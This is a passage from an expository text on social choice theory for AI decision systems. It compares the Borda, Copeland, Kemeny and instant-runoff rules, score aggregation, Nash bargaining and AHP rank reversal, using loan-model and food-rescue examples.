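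They attribute the remaining disagreement to Arrow's theorem, which they think implies that "no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome". This does not follow, because the theorem concerns rules for combining rankings, and the two models never rank a set of allocations. Each model proposes one allocation at a time, and the debate ends with two plans and no rule for combining them, so Arrow's independence condition does not apply.

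Arrow's conditions do not test whether an outcome is fair. If the hospital always adopted the plan of a model that followed Rawls, that model would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the plan might still be fair to every patient. Majority voting between two plans satisfies all five conditions and can still choose a cruel plan. The theorem also does not imply that negotiators will fail to agree.

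The paper does prove that different philosophies can recommend different allocations. Its example is a cake to be divided among six people. Maximising total enjoyment gives the whole cake to Alex, whose pleasure grows with every extra slice. Rawls's principle requires that Eli, who doesn't enjoy cake but wants to be included, also get a piece. These goals conflict, as predictive parity and equal error rates do, and a single doctor who accepted both principles would face the same conflict. Arrow's theorem would become relevant if the hospital ranked possible allocations under each philosophy and wanted one rule for combining these rankings in every case.

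Single-peaked preferences would be little help to such a hospital if it asked the patients. Suppose advocates for three patients vote on how to divide 60 hours of nursing, and each wants as many hours as possible for their own patient. A division of 30, 30 and 0 loses to one of 0, 40 and 20, since the second and third patients both gain. That division loses to 20, 0 and 40, which loses to 30, 30 and 0. An equal division also loses, because any two advocates can vote to split the third patient's hours between their own patients. Each of the three unequal divisions is some advocate's last choice among the three, so no ordering of them along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. The advocates could agree completely about what is at stake and still be no closer to a ranking.

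## Combining rankings

If the stakeholders' preferences do not fit a line, a bank that wants a rule for every profile has to give up a condition other than unrestricted domain, usually independence. The Borda count, the Copeland rule, the Kemeny rule and instant runoff all give up independence. None has a dictator, but they differ in how easily independence fails and in which other properties fail with it.

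None of the four settles the original cycle between the officer, the regulator and the association, so the examples below use more ballots.

### The Borda count

With m options, each ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points comes first. With three models, the points are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose five stakeholders vote, three with the ranking A, T, P and two with T, P, A. The first column shows the result:

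| | Original ballots | Two ballots become T, A, P | P withdrawn from the original ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Model T | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Model P | 2 | 0 | – |

T wins by a point. In the second column, the two stakeholders who had ranked P above A now rank A above P. Each gives A one more point, so A beats T 8 to 7. All five still order A and T as they did before, so the change of winner violates independence. The third column shows the separate problem of withdrawn options. Without P, a first place earns one point and a last place none, and A beats T 3 to 2.

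T's original victory has some justification, since everyone ranks T first or second, while two people rank A last. The Borda count gives a two-place lead twice the weight of a one-place lead, so the two ballots with T two places above A outweigh the three with A one place above T. However, places in a short ranking are weak evidence of how much people care.

Stakeholders can also gain under this rule by misreporting their rankings. If those two stakeholders honestly rank T first, A second and P third, A wins, but they can make T win by claiming to prefer P to A. McComb and colleagues quote Borda as saying that his scheme "is intended only for honest men".

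Arrow's other conditions hold. Point totals are numbers, so they always give a ranking, and if everyone prefers x to y, x gets more points than y on every ballot.

### Copeland and Kemeny

The Copeland rule compares every pair of options by majority vote. An option gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the net scores give the ranking. On the original five ballots, A beats both T and P by 3 to 2 and T beats P by 5 to 0, so the scores are 2 for A, 0 for T and −2 for P. Copeland puts A first, whereas Borda puts T first. A stays first under Copeland if the two stakeholders change their minds about P, because it still wins both its votes.

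With an odd number of stakeholders and no ties in their rankings, Copeland's method reproduces the majority ranking whenever there is one, so it can violate independence only if a cycle is involved. For the original loan cycle, it gives the three-way tie discussed earlier. If the regulator and the association then come to prefer A to P, the result becomes A, T, P, which violates independence. The method satisfies unanimity because an option that everyone prefers to y beats both y and every option that y beats.

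The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the stakeholders' rankings. Each pair that a stakeholder orders the other way counts as one disagreement. On the original ballots, the ranking A, T, P has four disagreements, because the same two stakeholders place both T and P above A. T, A, P has five, and every other ranking has more.

If the majorities form a cycle among three options, Kemeny's rule in effect ignores the narrowest one. Suppose two of seven stakeholders rank the models A, T, P, three rank them T, P, A and two rank them P, A, T. The majorities are 4 to 3 for A over T, 5 to 2 for T over P and 5 to 2 for P over A, so the rule ignores the majority for A over T and the result is T, P, A. If the two stakeholders who ranked P first move it to the bottom, the cycle disappears and the result is A, T, P. This violates independence, because the order of A and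 T has flipped although no stakeholder changed how they ranked those two.

Kemeny satisfies a weaker condition called local independence. If the bank withdraws the option at the top or bottom of the collective ranking, the order of the others can stay the same. If a different order of the remaining options caused fewer disagreements after the last option was withdrawn, Kemeny would have chosen that order, with the last option added at the bottom, over the original ranking. The Borda count fails this condition, since withdrawing the last-placed P reversed the order of A and T.

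Finding the best ranking can take a lot of computation. Three models have six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and no known method finds the best one quickly for every long list. This is hardly a problem for a bank with three models, but it could be for a system that ranks hundreds of options.

### Instant runoff

In each round of instant runoff, every ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining option, and the option with the fewest ballots drops out. The collective ranking is the reverse of the order of elimination.

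Suppose two of five stakeholders rank the models A, T, P, two rank them P, T, A and one ranks them T, P, A. T has only one first place, so it drops out. P then beats A by 3 to 2, and the result is P, A, T. The rule ranks T last even though a majority of 3 to 2 prefers it to each of the other models, because most of T's support consists of second places, which the first round ignores. If the two stakeholders with the ranking P, T, A change it to T, P, A, the result becomes T, A, P. T has moved from below A to above it, again without anyone changing how they compare the two.

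Instant runoff can violate unanimity as well. If all five stakeholders rank the models A, T, P, neither T nor P gets any first-place votes. A coin toss might then eliminate T first and rank it below P, even though everyone prefers T to P. Breaking such ties with Borda points would solve this.

Extra support can also make a model lose. If six of 17 stakeholders rank the models A > T > P, five P > A > T, four T > P > A and two T > A > P, then P drops out first and A beats T by 11 to 6. If the last two stakeholders move A to first place, T drops out first instead, and P beats A by 9 to 8.

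### How often the conditions fail

These examples prove that failures can happen, but they don't show how often. McComb and colleagues estimated the frequency by simulating design teams that choose between drinking mugs.

Researchers asked 51 students to handle 22 ceramic mugs and rate each from 1 to 10. The mugs differed in height, base width and handle curve, and each feature came in three versions, which made 27 designs possible. Two of the mugs were identical, and the researchers discarded the answers of 15 students whose ratings for that pair differed by more than a point. They then used nine of each remaining student's ratings to fit a formula that predicts that student's rating from the three features. The predictions were off by an average of 1.17 points on mugs held back for testing.

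The simulated team members were not the students themselves. The researchers drew new formulas from the distribution of the fitted ones, then used them to rank three to six mugs chosen at random. For comparison, they also shuffled rankings at random. They generated 1,000 profiles of each kind for every combination of team size (3 to 15) and number of mugs. Besides Borda, Copeland and instant runoff, they tested plurality, which counts only first places, and veto, which counts only last places. The table gives the percentage of profiles in which each rule failed:

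| | Unanimity, mug preferences | Unanimity, random | Independence, mug preferences | Independence, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 0 | 0 | 33.4 | 84.9 |
| Borda | 0 | 0 | 60.9 | 88.2 |
| Instant runoff | 12.6 | 2.6 | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| Veto | 8.1 | 2.8 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Plurality | 12.5 | 2.9 | 96.1 | 98.8 |

The failures of unanimity must all come from ties. Under plurality, for instance, an option that everyone ranks below x gets no first places, so it can at most tie with x, and only if x has none either. Ties probably also explain why unanimity fails more often when people agree more, since a few popular mugs then get all the first places and the others are tied.

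The independence figures measure whether the order of the mugs changed when others joined or left the list, which is the requirement about withdrawn options, not Arrow's condition. The test was severe because a single change anywhere in the order counted as a failure. The researchers removed every possible subset of the mugs and separately added every design not yet on the list, so the order for a profile with three mugs had to stay the same through three withdrawals and 24 additions. A bank whose lawyers rule out one model faces a much smaller risk than the table suggests. Many failures are also harmless, since a swap near the bottom does not matter to someone who needs only a winner. McComb and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dym, Wood and Scott, which found that Borda's failures rarely affected the most preferred designs.

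The differences between rules are more informative than the absolute pass rates, and Copeland did best on both kinds of profile. It was also the hardest to manipulate. If a team member knew everyone else's ranking, at least one member could have gained by misreporting their own in 2.5% of mug profiles under Copeland and 22.7% under Borda. McComb and colleagues recommend Copeland, preferably with many people and few options. Under those conditions, it passed their test on over 80% of mug profiles.

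That figure is probably too optimistic for the bank. All the simulated team members came from one distribution with a single peak, so they tended to like the same mugs. A loan officer and an applicants' association have conflicting interests, so their rankings may be more like the random ones. The study did not include the Kemeny rule.

### Ranking food banks with learned preferences

People can rank three models by hand, but not hundreds of options several times a day, so a system based on their views has to predict them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has surplus food, the nonprofit's dispatchers choose an organisation to receive it and a volunteer drives it there. The nearest recipients are often in wealthier areas, so keeping drives short can conflict with meeting need. The lecture *Social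 Choice and AI* uses the project to illustrate "virtual democracy", in which software predicts each person's ranking and a voting rule combines the predictions.

Three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part (a couple who volunteered together counted as one). Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. From the answers, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the factors for each participant. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the study, ten said the fitted version represented them better than the one they wrote.

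For each donation, the system produces 23 rankings of the eligible recipients and combines them with a Borda count, weighted by stakeholder group. All but one of the participants consulted thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and their proposals averaged 46% for employees, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Most donors agreed that donors should have the least say. Since only three employees share the 46%, each employee's ranking has about five times the weight of a recipient organisation's.

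A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with their Borda scores and their average rank in each group, and makes the final choice. Often none of the twelve was any group's first choice, which is typical of Borda because it favours options that many people rank fairly high. Seven participants, however, wanted to see each group's favourite as well.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations:

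| | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better on every measure, but in the simulation every recipient answered the phone and accepted the delivery. The test also does not show that voting produced the improvement. Every participant's model included both need and distance, and the researchers did not compare Borda with another voting rule or with a single formula. Software that tracked who had recently gone without food might have achieved much of the same improvement.

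The system gives up only one of Arrow's conditions, independence. The weights do not change this, because no individual has enough weight to be a dictator and a weighted total still respects unanimous preferences. But independence and the related requirement about withdrawn options matter more here than in a choice that a bank makes once, because the list of eligible recipients changes with each donation. Some are closed and others can't take the type of food, so whether a pantry ranks above a shelter can depend on whether a third organisation is open that afternoon. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They think strategic answers are unlikely to benefit the people who give them, because one set of answers affects many unpredictable decisions. This seems right for a volunteer, but a small pantry in a poor area could still gain by exaggerating how much it cares about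 small size and poverty.

Participants generally trusted the system and thought the process was fair. Their approval of Borda itself is weaker evidence, because three said they had trouble thinking of an alternative. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after she saw how little weight its staff's models gave to income and food access.

In 2019 the researchers were still planning to deploy the system. Lee now states on her website that Food Rescue Hero, a software platform for food rescue organisations, has adopted the algorithm. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) describes a tool that grew out of research with Lee. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, and ranks the rest higher if they are close or have waited a long time. The account doesn't mention stakeholder models or a vote. The factors that stakeholders helped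 to identify are evidently used in practice, but it is unclear whether the aggregation rule is. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) also uses the stakeholder models of 18 participants in simulations.

### Errors in the predicted rankings

On 50 new questions, the fitted models in Lee and colleagues' study correctly predicted their owners' answers 83% of the time on average, ranging from 56% to 94%. An earlier report on the project, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), gave a figure of roughly 90%.

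Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because it tolerates errors in predicted rankings. Some of the same researchers, led by Anson Kahng, proved in 2019 that Borda's result on noisy predictions is likely to match its result on the true rankings. Rules that always follow a majority ranking where one exists, such as Copeland and Kemeny, lack this guarantee. If a model wrongly swaps two neighbouring recipients in one ranking, Borda moves only one point from one to the other. Copeland counts a win by 12 to 11 the same as a win by 23 to 0, so the same mistake can turn a narrow win into a loss. This is a reason to prefer Borda for predicted rankings, even if Copeland is better for rankings that people write themselves.

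Such guarantees assume that errors are random and so tend to cancel out, but some errors in the food project were systematic. Some employees preferred medium-sized organisations, for example, but a weighted sum can favour only large or small ones. No voting rule can correct a mistake that many of the models share.

A stakeholder's true ranking is not always clear. One employee's answers to the paired questions put travel time first, but the rule she wrote herself favoured poverty and income. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) similarly reports that a developer of a resource-allocation system found that stakeholders often ended the process with very different priorities from those they started with.

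A designer must also decide how many people to ask and how many questions to ask each. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines an option's normalised Borda score as the share of its comparisons that it wins, and derives an upper limit on the error when n users each judge d pairs. In large samples, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many users halve it. Asking each user more questions helps only up to a point, because further answers from the same people give no information about everyone else. With ten options that appear equally often, the main part of the limit stops improving at 100 questions per user.

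*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) asks instead how much total satisfaction a rule can lose when the voters themselves make errors. A parameter β describes how reliably they pick the option they like more. The best option can then be better than Borda's winner by a factor of at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 5 when β is 5. The limit is the same for Copeland, so on this measure neither rule has the better guarantee. Oddly, it gets worse as voters become more reliable. Errors are more common when two options seem almost equal, so their frequency shows how strongly people feel, and perfectly consistent voters don't provide that information.

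### Minorities and repeated decisions

All of these rules can meet most of Arrow's conditions and still neglect a minority every time. Cissé and Mouhoub (2026), in *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*, tested Borda and other classical rules on films, dating profiles, teachers and academic authors. On the author data, lists based on Borda contained no women. Their alternative merges users with similar tastes before applying a voting rule, and accepts a merger only if measures of equity, diversity and inclusion stay within set limits. It narrowed the gap between women and men on the author data but not on the dating data, and no method met all three goals on every dataset. Merging may also reduce the influence of common tastes, since many similar users become one voter, and the majority might reasonably object to its members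 counting for less.

Cissé and Mouhoub also describe SCRUF-D, a recommender system in which each fairness concern has its own ranking of the items. A rule such as Borda or Copeland combines these rankings with the recommender's. The criteria take the place of voters, so someone has to decide how much each one counts.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) gives that decision to the participants. It describes a process for funding community projects in which people vote on projects and distribute points among shared values. If "curiosity and interest" receives 19% of the points, it is allocated 19% of the money set aside for values. The participants decide together how to balance values against individual votes. The system then funds projects one at a time from these virtual budgets and gives each participant a receipt. A minority with its own budget can secure something even if it loses every majority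 vote. The same idea could suit food donations, which arrive every day, but a bank that adopts a single loan model has no series of decisions to divide among stakeholders.

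## Combining scores

A ranking shows that the loan officer prefers A to P, but not how strongly. The bank could ask for scores instead. Suppose it sets T aside for the moment and has two stakeholders score the other models from 0 to 1, the officer on the bank's behalf and the association on the applicants' behalf:

| | Bank | Applicants | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
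| Model P | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.4 |

Two opposed rankings would cancel out, but the scores break the tie. Replacing P with A raises the bank's score by 0.5 and lowers the applicants' by only 0.4, so A has the higher sum. But if the association had used a scale from 0 to 2, the same opinions would have given A 0.6 and P 1.4, and P would have won by 1.8 to 1.5. Adding scores makes sense only if a point means the same for both stakeholders, and the scores alone don't show whether it does.

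### Sen's result

In Amartya Sen's 1970 extension of Arrow's framework, each stakeholder i has a utility function Uᵢ that gives every option a number, and the aggregation rule turns every list of such functions into a collective ordering. Arrow's conditions carry over, but independence is easier to satisfy because the collective order of x and y may now depend on everyone's numbers for x and y, including the size of the gaps between them, but not on the numbers for any other option.

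How much this helps depends on which features of the scores are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen specified when two lists of utility functions contain the same information, and required a rule to give the same result for both. Suppose each stakeholder's scores have their own arbitrary unit and zero point. Replacing any Uᵢ with aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive, then leaves the information unchanged. One can compare the officer's gap between A and P with her gap between A and T, but not with the association's gap between A and P.

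Sen proved that the impossibility remains under this assumption. With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions, even though every stakeholder has given numbers. For example, if the bank multiplies all the officer's scores by 0.02 and adds 0.882, her score for A stays at 0.9 while her score for P rises from 0.4 to 0.89. Her strong preference for A over P now looks faint, yet the rule must treat the two versions alike. Her score for T changes too, but by independence it cannot affect how the rule orders A and P. Since stretching and shifting can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, the rule can use only each stakeholder's ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

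The strength of a stakeholder's preference between two options therefore has to be measured against something else. Measuring it against another stakeholder's strength of preference requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one stakeholder's gains or levels of satisfaction can be compared with another's. Measuring it against a third option is ruled out by Arrow's independence condition. Methods for combining scores use one or the other, sometimes without their designers noticing.

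### Comparing stakeholders with each other

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard the first yardstick as the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. The comparisons can concern gains or levels. For example, someone might judge that the bank would gain more from A than the applicants would lose. A comparison of levels might instead show that the applicants would be worse off under A than the bank would be under P, but not by how much.

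Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, match the comparisons that a designer can justify with the rules that they permit. They write for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, and they assume unanimity, independence and continuity (tiny changes in the scores never overturn a clear result). Roughly, the matches are:

| What one can compare across stakeholders | Changes to the scores that must not matter | Rule |
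|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretching and shifting each stakeholder's scores separately | One stakeholder decides |
| Gains | Stretching all scores equally, shifting each stakeholder's separately | The sum, possibly weighted |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | The lowest score |
| Gains and levels | Stretching and shifting all scores equally | The average, adjusted for inequality |

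The sum fits the second row because adding a constant to one stakeholder's scores raises every option's total by the same amount. In the third row, a rule that treats all stakeholders equally could also rank options by their highest or median score. Hall and colleagues arrive at the lowest score by requiring that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes the outcome worse if it leaves their order unchanged.

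According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both the sum and the lowest score satisfy all of Arrow's conditions if the comparisons behind them are sound. They can still disagree: A wins under the sum, but P wins under the lowest score because its worse-off side has 0.4, compared with 0.3 in A. Doubling the applicants' scores reverses both results, with A's lowest score rising to 0.6 and P's staying at 0.4. Both rules also have well-known weaknesses. The sum ignores who gets the benefit, and the lowest score lets the slightest gain for the worst-off outweigh any loss to everyone else, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

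Money is easier to compare than feelings, but someone still has to decide whether a euro of lost interest to the bank counts as much as a euro of extra cost to a poor loan applicant. Arrow himself allowed for judgements such as "I would rather be myself under A than you under P", which he called extended sympathy. D'Aspremont and Gevers warn that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about such matters and that the theory can't settle their dispute. In the example, P wins if someone decides that a point for the applicants is worth more than 1.25 points for the bank.

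Hall and colleagues advise designers to settle which comparisons they can defend before they choose a rule, and to publish both. Their example is a grid that cannot take all the power from its customers' solar panels. If a lost kilowatt-hour means the same to everyone, the operator should minimise the total loss. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, it should give priority to whoever loses most. This advice would also suit a bank, because the officer and the association would have to argue about the scale rather than a formula that conceals it.

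Stakeholders can also exaggerate their scores. The association could claim 0 for A and 1 for P, and P would win the sum by 1.4 to 0.9. A fixed scale limits such claims but doesn't prevent them. Hall and colleagues see an advantage in measured quantities, such as how much power each customer loses, because nobody can misreport them. However, these measurements may not reflect what people care about.

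### Grades with a shared meaning

Levels need not be numbers. Suppose the three stakeholders behind the original majority cycle grade all three models:

| | Officer | Regulator | Association | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Model T | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Model P | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

The grades agree with the three rankings, but the bank now gets a result, with T first and A and P tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, for an odd number of stakeholders, ranking options by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. For example, changing P's grades cannot affect the order of A and T.

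Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of this method, insist that voters share a common language of grades. Without one, harsh marking can change the result. If the association's grades should each be one step higher, for example, A and T tie for first place. If stakeholders may each choose their own threshold for "good", the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies. A bank could reduce the problem by describing each grade in advance, for instance by saying how large a gap in approval rates still counts as acceptable.

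### A third option as the yardstick

In the first table, P has the higher product, 0.28 to 0.27. If the applicants' scores double, both products double, and P is still ahead, 0.56 to 0.54. So the ranking by product, unlike the ranking by sum, does not depend on the size of anyone's points. It does depend on where each scale has its zero, because adding a constant to one side's scores changes the two products by different amounts.

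The mathematician John Nash, who proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950, took the zero from a fallback d, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The rule maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. For two stakeholders, this is

[U₁(x) − U₁(d)] × [U₂(x) − U₂(d)].

The first table assumes a fallback, such as no lending, that is worth 0 to both sides. But the bank could invest its money in government bonds. If that makes the fallback worth 0.1 to the bank, A's product is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and P's is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so A wins. Any value above 0.025 reverses the result.

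Nobody's scores for A and P have changed, so the rule violates Arrow's independence condition. Hall and colleagues defend this as a limited and visible departure, since they let the result depend on only one fixed benchmark. They show that, without comparisons between stakeholders, the remaining rule is the product (with an exponent for each stakeholder if some deserve more weight). The product still can't completely rank every list because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, Nash's formula does not cover options that somebody finds no better than the fallback.

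Nash's theory also has a condition called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but a system that meets it may still fail Arrow's condition of the same name. Nash's condition applies when options are removed and the scores stay the same. If the bank withdraws losing options and keeps the fallback, the winner must stay the winner. Arrow's condition applies when the scores change and the list of options stays the same. The product satisfies Nash's condition because each option's product is unaffected by the other candidates, but it fails Arrow's because every product depends on the fallback's scores.

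A more common approach is to stretch each stakeholder's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this relative utilitarianism. It uses two yardsticks for each person, the top and the bottom of the list. Arrow objected that adding an option that everyone considers worst could upset the order at the top. The loan example shows how. With only A and P on the list, each gets a 1 and a 0, so they tie. Now add a bad model R:

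| Scores of R (bank, applicants) | Rescaled sum for A | Rescaled sum for P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| 0, 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Both stakeholders rank R last in both rows, but A wins in the first and P in the second. D'Aspremont and Gevers think the objection loses its force if the list always includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person, because no new option can then move the bottom of the scale. The list would also have to include the best outcome imaginable for each person, to keep the top of the scale fixed.

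### A system that predicts each stakeholder's scores

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, build both yardsticks into one framework for decision support. When a new loan application arrives, one model predicts what would happen after each possible action. A separate model for each stakeholder predicts how desirable that stakeholder would find each combination of action and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the two gives the expected reward of action a for stakeholder i,

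Eᵢ(a) = Σₒ f(o | a) × qᵢ(a, o),

where f is the predicted probability of outcome o and qᵢ is the predicted reward. Suppose a full loan has a 70% chance of full repayment, a 20% chance of partial repayment and a 10% chance of none, and the bank's rewards for these are 1, 0.4 and 0. The bank's expected reward is then 0.7 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.78.

A "compromise function" turns these expected rewards into a recommendation. It can maximise the sum of the rewards, the lowest reward or Nash's product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead measures each stakeholder's gain over the fallback as a share of their largest possible gain, and picks the action that makes the smallest share as large as possible. Compromise programming minimises the distance from everyone's ideal. The framework also includes one-sided strategies, such as always doing what the bank prefers. It then gives every strategy a composite score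 for accuracy, fairness, profit and similar measures, and applies the highest-scoring strategy to new cases.

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. The first came from Lending Club, an American loan platform, with three actions (grant, grant a lower amount, refuse), three repayment outcomes, and a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders. Single-aim strategies tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity. The conflict between performance and fairness grew in a variant where the bank valued approvals only if it expected full repayment, while the applicant valued them regardless. Better prediction models and more data improved the accuracy and profit of the single-aim strategies, without clearly changing how the compromise functions compared.

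The other dataset came from a trial of home visits for infants, with cognitive test scores as the outcome. The stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent, and the system had to select which children would receive visits. A strategy that only maximised test scores recommended visits for every child. The provider has reason to resist this because it also considers costs.

The main weakness of both tests is that the researchers wrote the rewards themselves. They started from what a typical bank, parent or regulator might want and added random noise. The results show how the rules respond to these assumed preferences, but not whether real stakeholders would accept the recommendations. Vineis and colleagues leave collecting real preferences to future work. The reward models also score one applicant at a time, so they cannot capture some preferences, such as a regulator's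 demand for equal approval rates. Demographic parity enters only later, as part of the composite score.

### What scaling to the same range assumes

Vineis and colleagues say that they scale rewards to between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality" to make them comparable. The scaling does not affect the results of two of their rules, Nash's product of gains over a fallback and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Both give the same result when a stakeholder's rewards are stretched or shifted, as long as the reference points are stretched or shifted in the same way.

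The claim is wrong for the sum, the lowest reward and compromise programming. The results of these rules depend on how much one stakeholder's gain counts against another's, and scaling decides that. In the loan example, rescaling turned A's lead in the sum into a tie. Giving everyone's scores a common range doesn't make them comparable either. It treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, although a refused applicant may lose her home while the bank loses a little interest. One could defend this as a form of equal treatment, but it is a value judgement and the designers should present it as one.

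Vineis and colleagues initially assume that stakeholders report truthfully. They later derive a limit on how far the composite score can fall if a coalition shifts its expected rewards by at most δ. The limit has one term proportional to δ, one proportional to δ², and one that covers an approximation in the calculation. They leave the constants for each rule unspecified, so a bank cannot yet calculate the limit. Their proof that large enough gaps between strategies preserve the strategies' order is incomplete, because it accounts for the approximation but not for how misreporting changes the scores.

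### A scale that moves with the list

The composite score has a separate problem. To put different measures on one scale, the framework rescales each by its range among the candidate strategies:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Consider two measures with equal weights, such as accuracy and the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. Strategy X scores 0.90 and 0.60, and strategy Y scores 0.80 and 0.70. Their composite scores depend on which third strategy is on the list:

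| | With a third strategy at (0.50, 0.65) | With a third strategy at (0.85, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Third strategy | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first case, accuracy runs from 0.50 to 0.90, so X scores 1 and Y scores 0.75. The ratio runs from 0.60 to 0.70, so X scores 0 and Y scores 1. In the second case, accuracy runs from 0.80 to 0.90 and the ratio from 0.20 to 0.70, so X scores 1 and 0.8, while Y scores 0 and 1. The ranking of X and Y reverses although neither has changed, so the method violates independence, as Minatel and colleagues' weights did. Without a third strategy, X and Y would tie.

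"Equal weights" is misleading here. In the first case, accuracy has four times the range of the ratio, so a point on the ratio counts four times as much as a point of accuracy. In the second case, a point of accuracy counts five times as much as a point on the ratio. The one-sided strategies in Vineis and colleagues' framework make this worse because they are extreme and so likely to set the ends of the range.

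The bank can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees the candidates. If both scales run from 0 to 1, X and Y tie at 0.75 whatever else is on the list. Other ends would favour X or Y, so the bank is again choosing an exchange rate, but it does so openly and only once.

### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts have argued about a similar failure for more than forty years. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, people compare options two at a time on each criterion and say how many times better one is than the other. The method turns the answers into shares that add up to one on each criterion, then takes a weighted average of each option's shares across criteria. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, reported rank reversal, in which adding an option can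 change the order of the existing ones even if nobody has changed their mind about those.

Suppose an officer judges A four times as good as P on accuracy and P three times as good as A on fairness, and weights the criteria equally. A's shares are 0.80 on accuracy and 0.25 on fairness, an average of 0.525, against 0.475 for P. The data science team then adds A2, an exact copy of A. The ratio of A to A2 to P is now 4 to 4 to 1 on accuracy, so A's share falls to 0.444. On fairness the ratio is 1 to 1 to 3, and A's share falls to 0.20. The averages become 0.322 for A, 0.322 for A2 and 0.356 for P, so adding the copy moves P into first place.

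In *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella generated random judgements about four options on five criteria, then estimated how often removing one option changed the order of the other three. When the criteria had equal weights, the order changed in about 23% of cases. Reversals became less common as more of the weight went to one criterion, and were impossible when that criterion had all of it.

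In another simulation, with groups of five, Fedrizzi and colleagues found fewer reversals after averaging the members' judgements. This may simply be because averaging makes extreme judgements milder, so removing an option changes the shares less. The researchers suggest a connection with consensus, but the simulated judgements were random and so contained none. Real judgements are not random, so an actual committee could have a higher or lower rate of reversals.

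Saaty defended rank reversal as legitimate, and it is sometimes reasonable, because the officer may learn something from a new model that makes her reconsider her judgements of the old ones. In the example, however, she has learned nothing new and her judgements are unchanged. The order has changed only because the shares have to add up to one.

There are two simple remedies. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes linking the weights to the scaling. When A2 joins the list, the points for accuracy rise from 5 to 9 and those for fairness from 4 to 5. If the officer increases the two weights in the same proportions, A and P return to 0.525 and 0.475. The other remedy is to multiply instead of adding. Barzilai and Golany showed in *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules* (1994) that multiplicative procedures avoid the problem. With equal weights, A scores √(4 × 1/3),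 or about 1.15, times as high as P, with or without A2. This works because the officer says how many times better one model is than another, which already gives the scale a zero, whereas Nash's product had to take its zero from a fallback.

### Showing the trade-off

Another response is to combine fewer of the scores. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) calculates two numbers for each lending policy: the lender's utility and a "social planner's" rating of how the policy treats different groups of applicants. It then plots the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is better on one number without being worse on the other. Stakeholders look at this set before they choose a policy.

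The planner can be egalitarian and minimise the difference in average utility between groups, or Rawlsian and maximise the utility of the worst-off group. On a German credit dataset, policies with separate rules for each group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Closing the gap in average utility completely left the lender with less than 75%. A bank that required "no gap" before seeing the front would not know how much utility it was giving up. Gupta and colleagues also found that policies chosen for accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when their consequences were measured in utilities.

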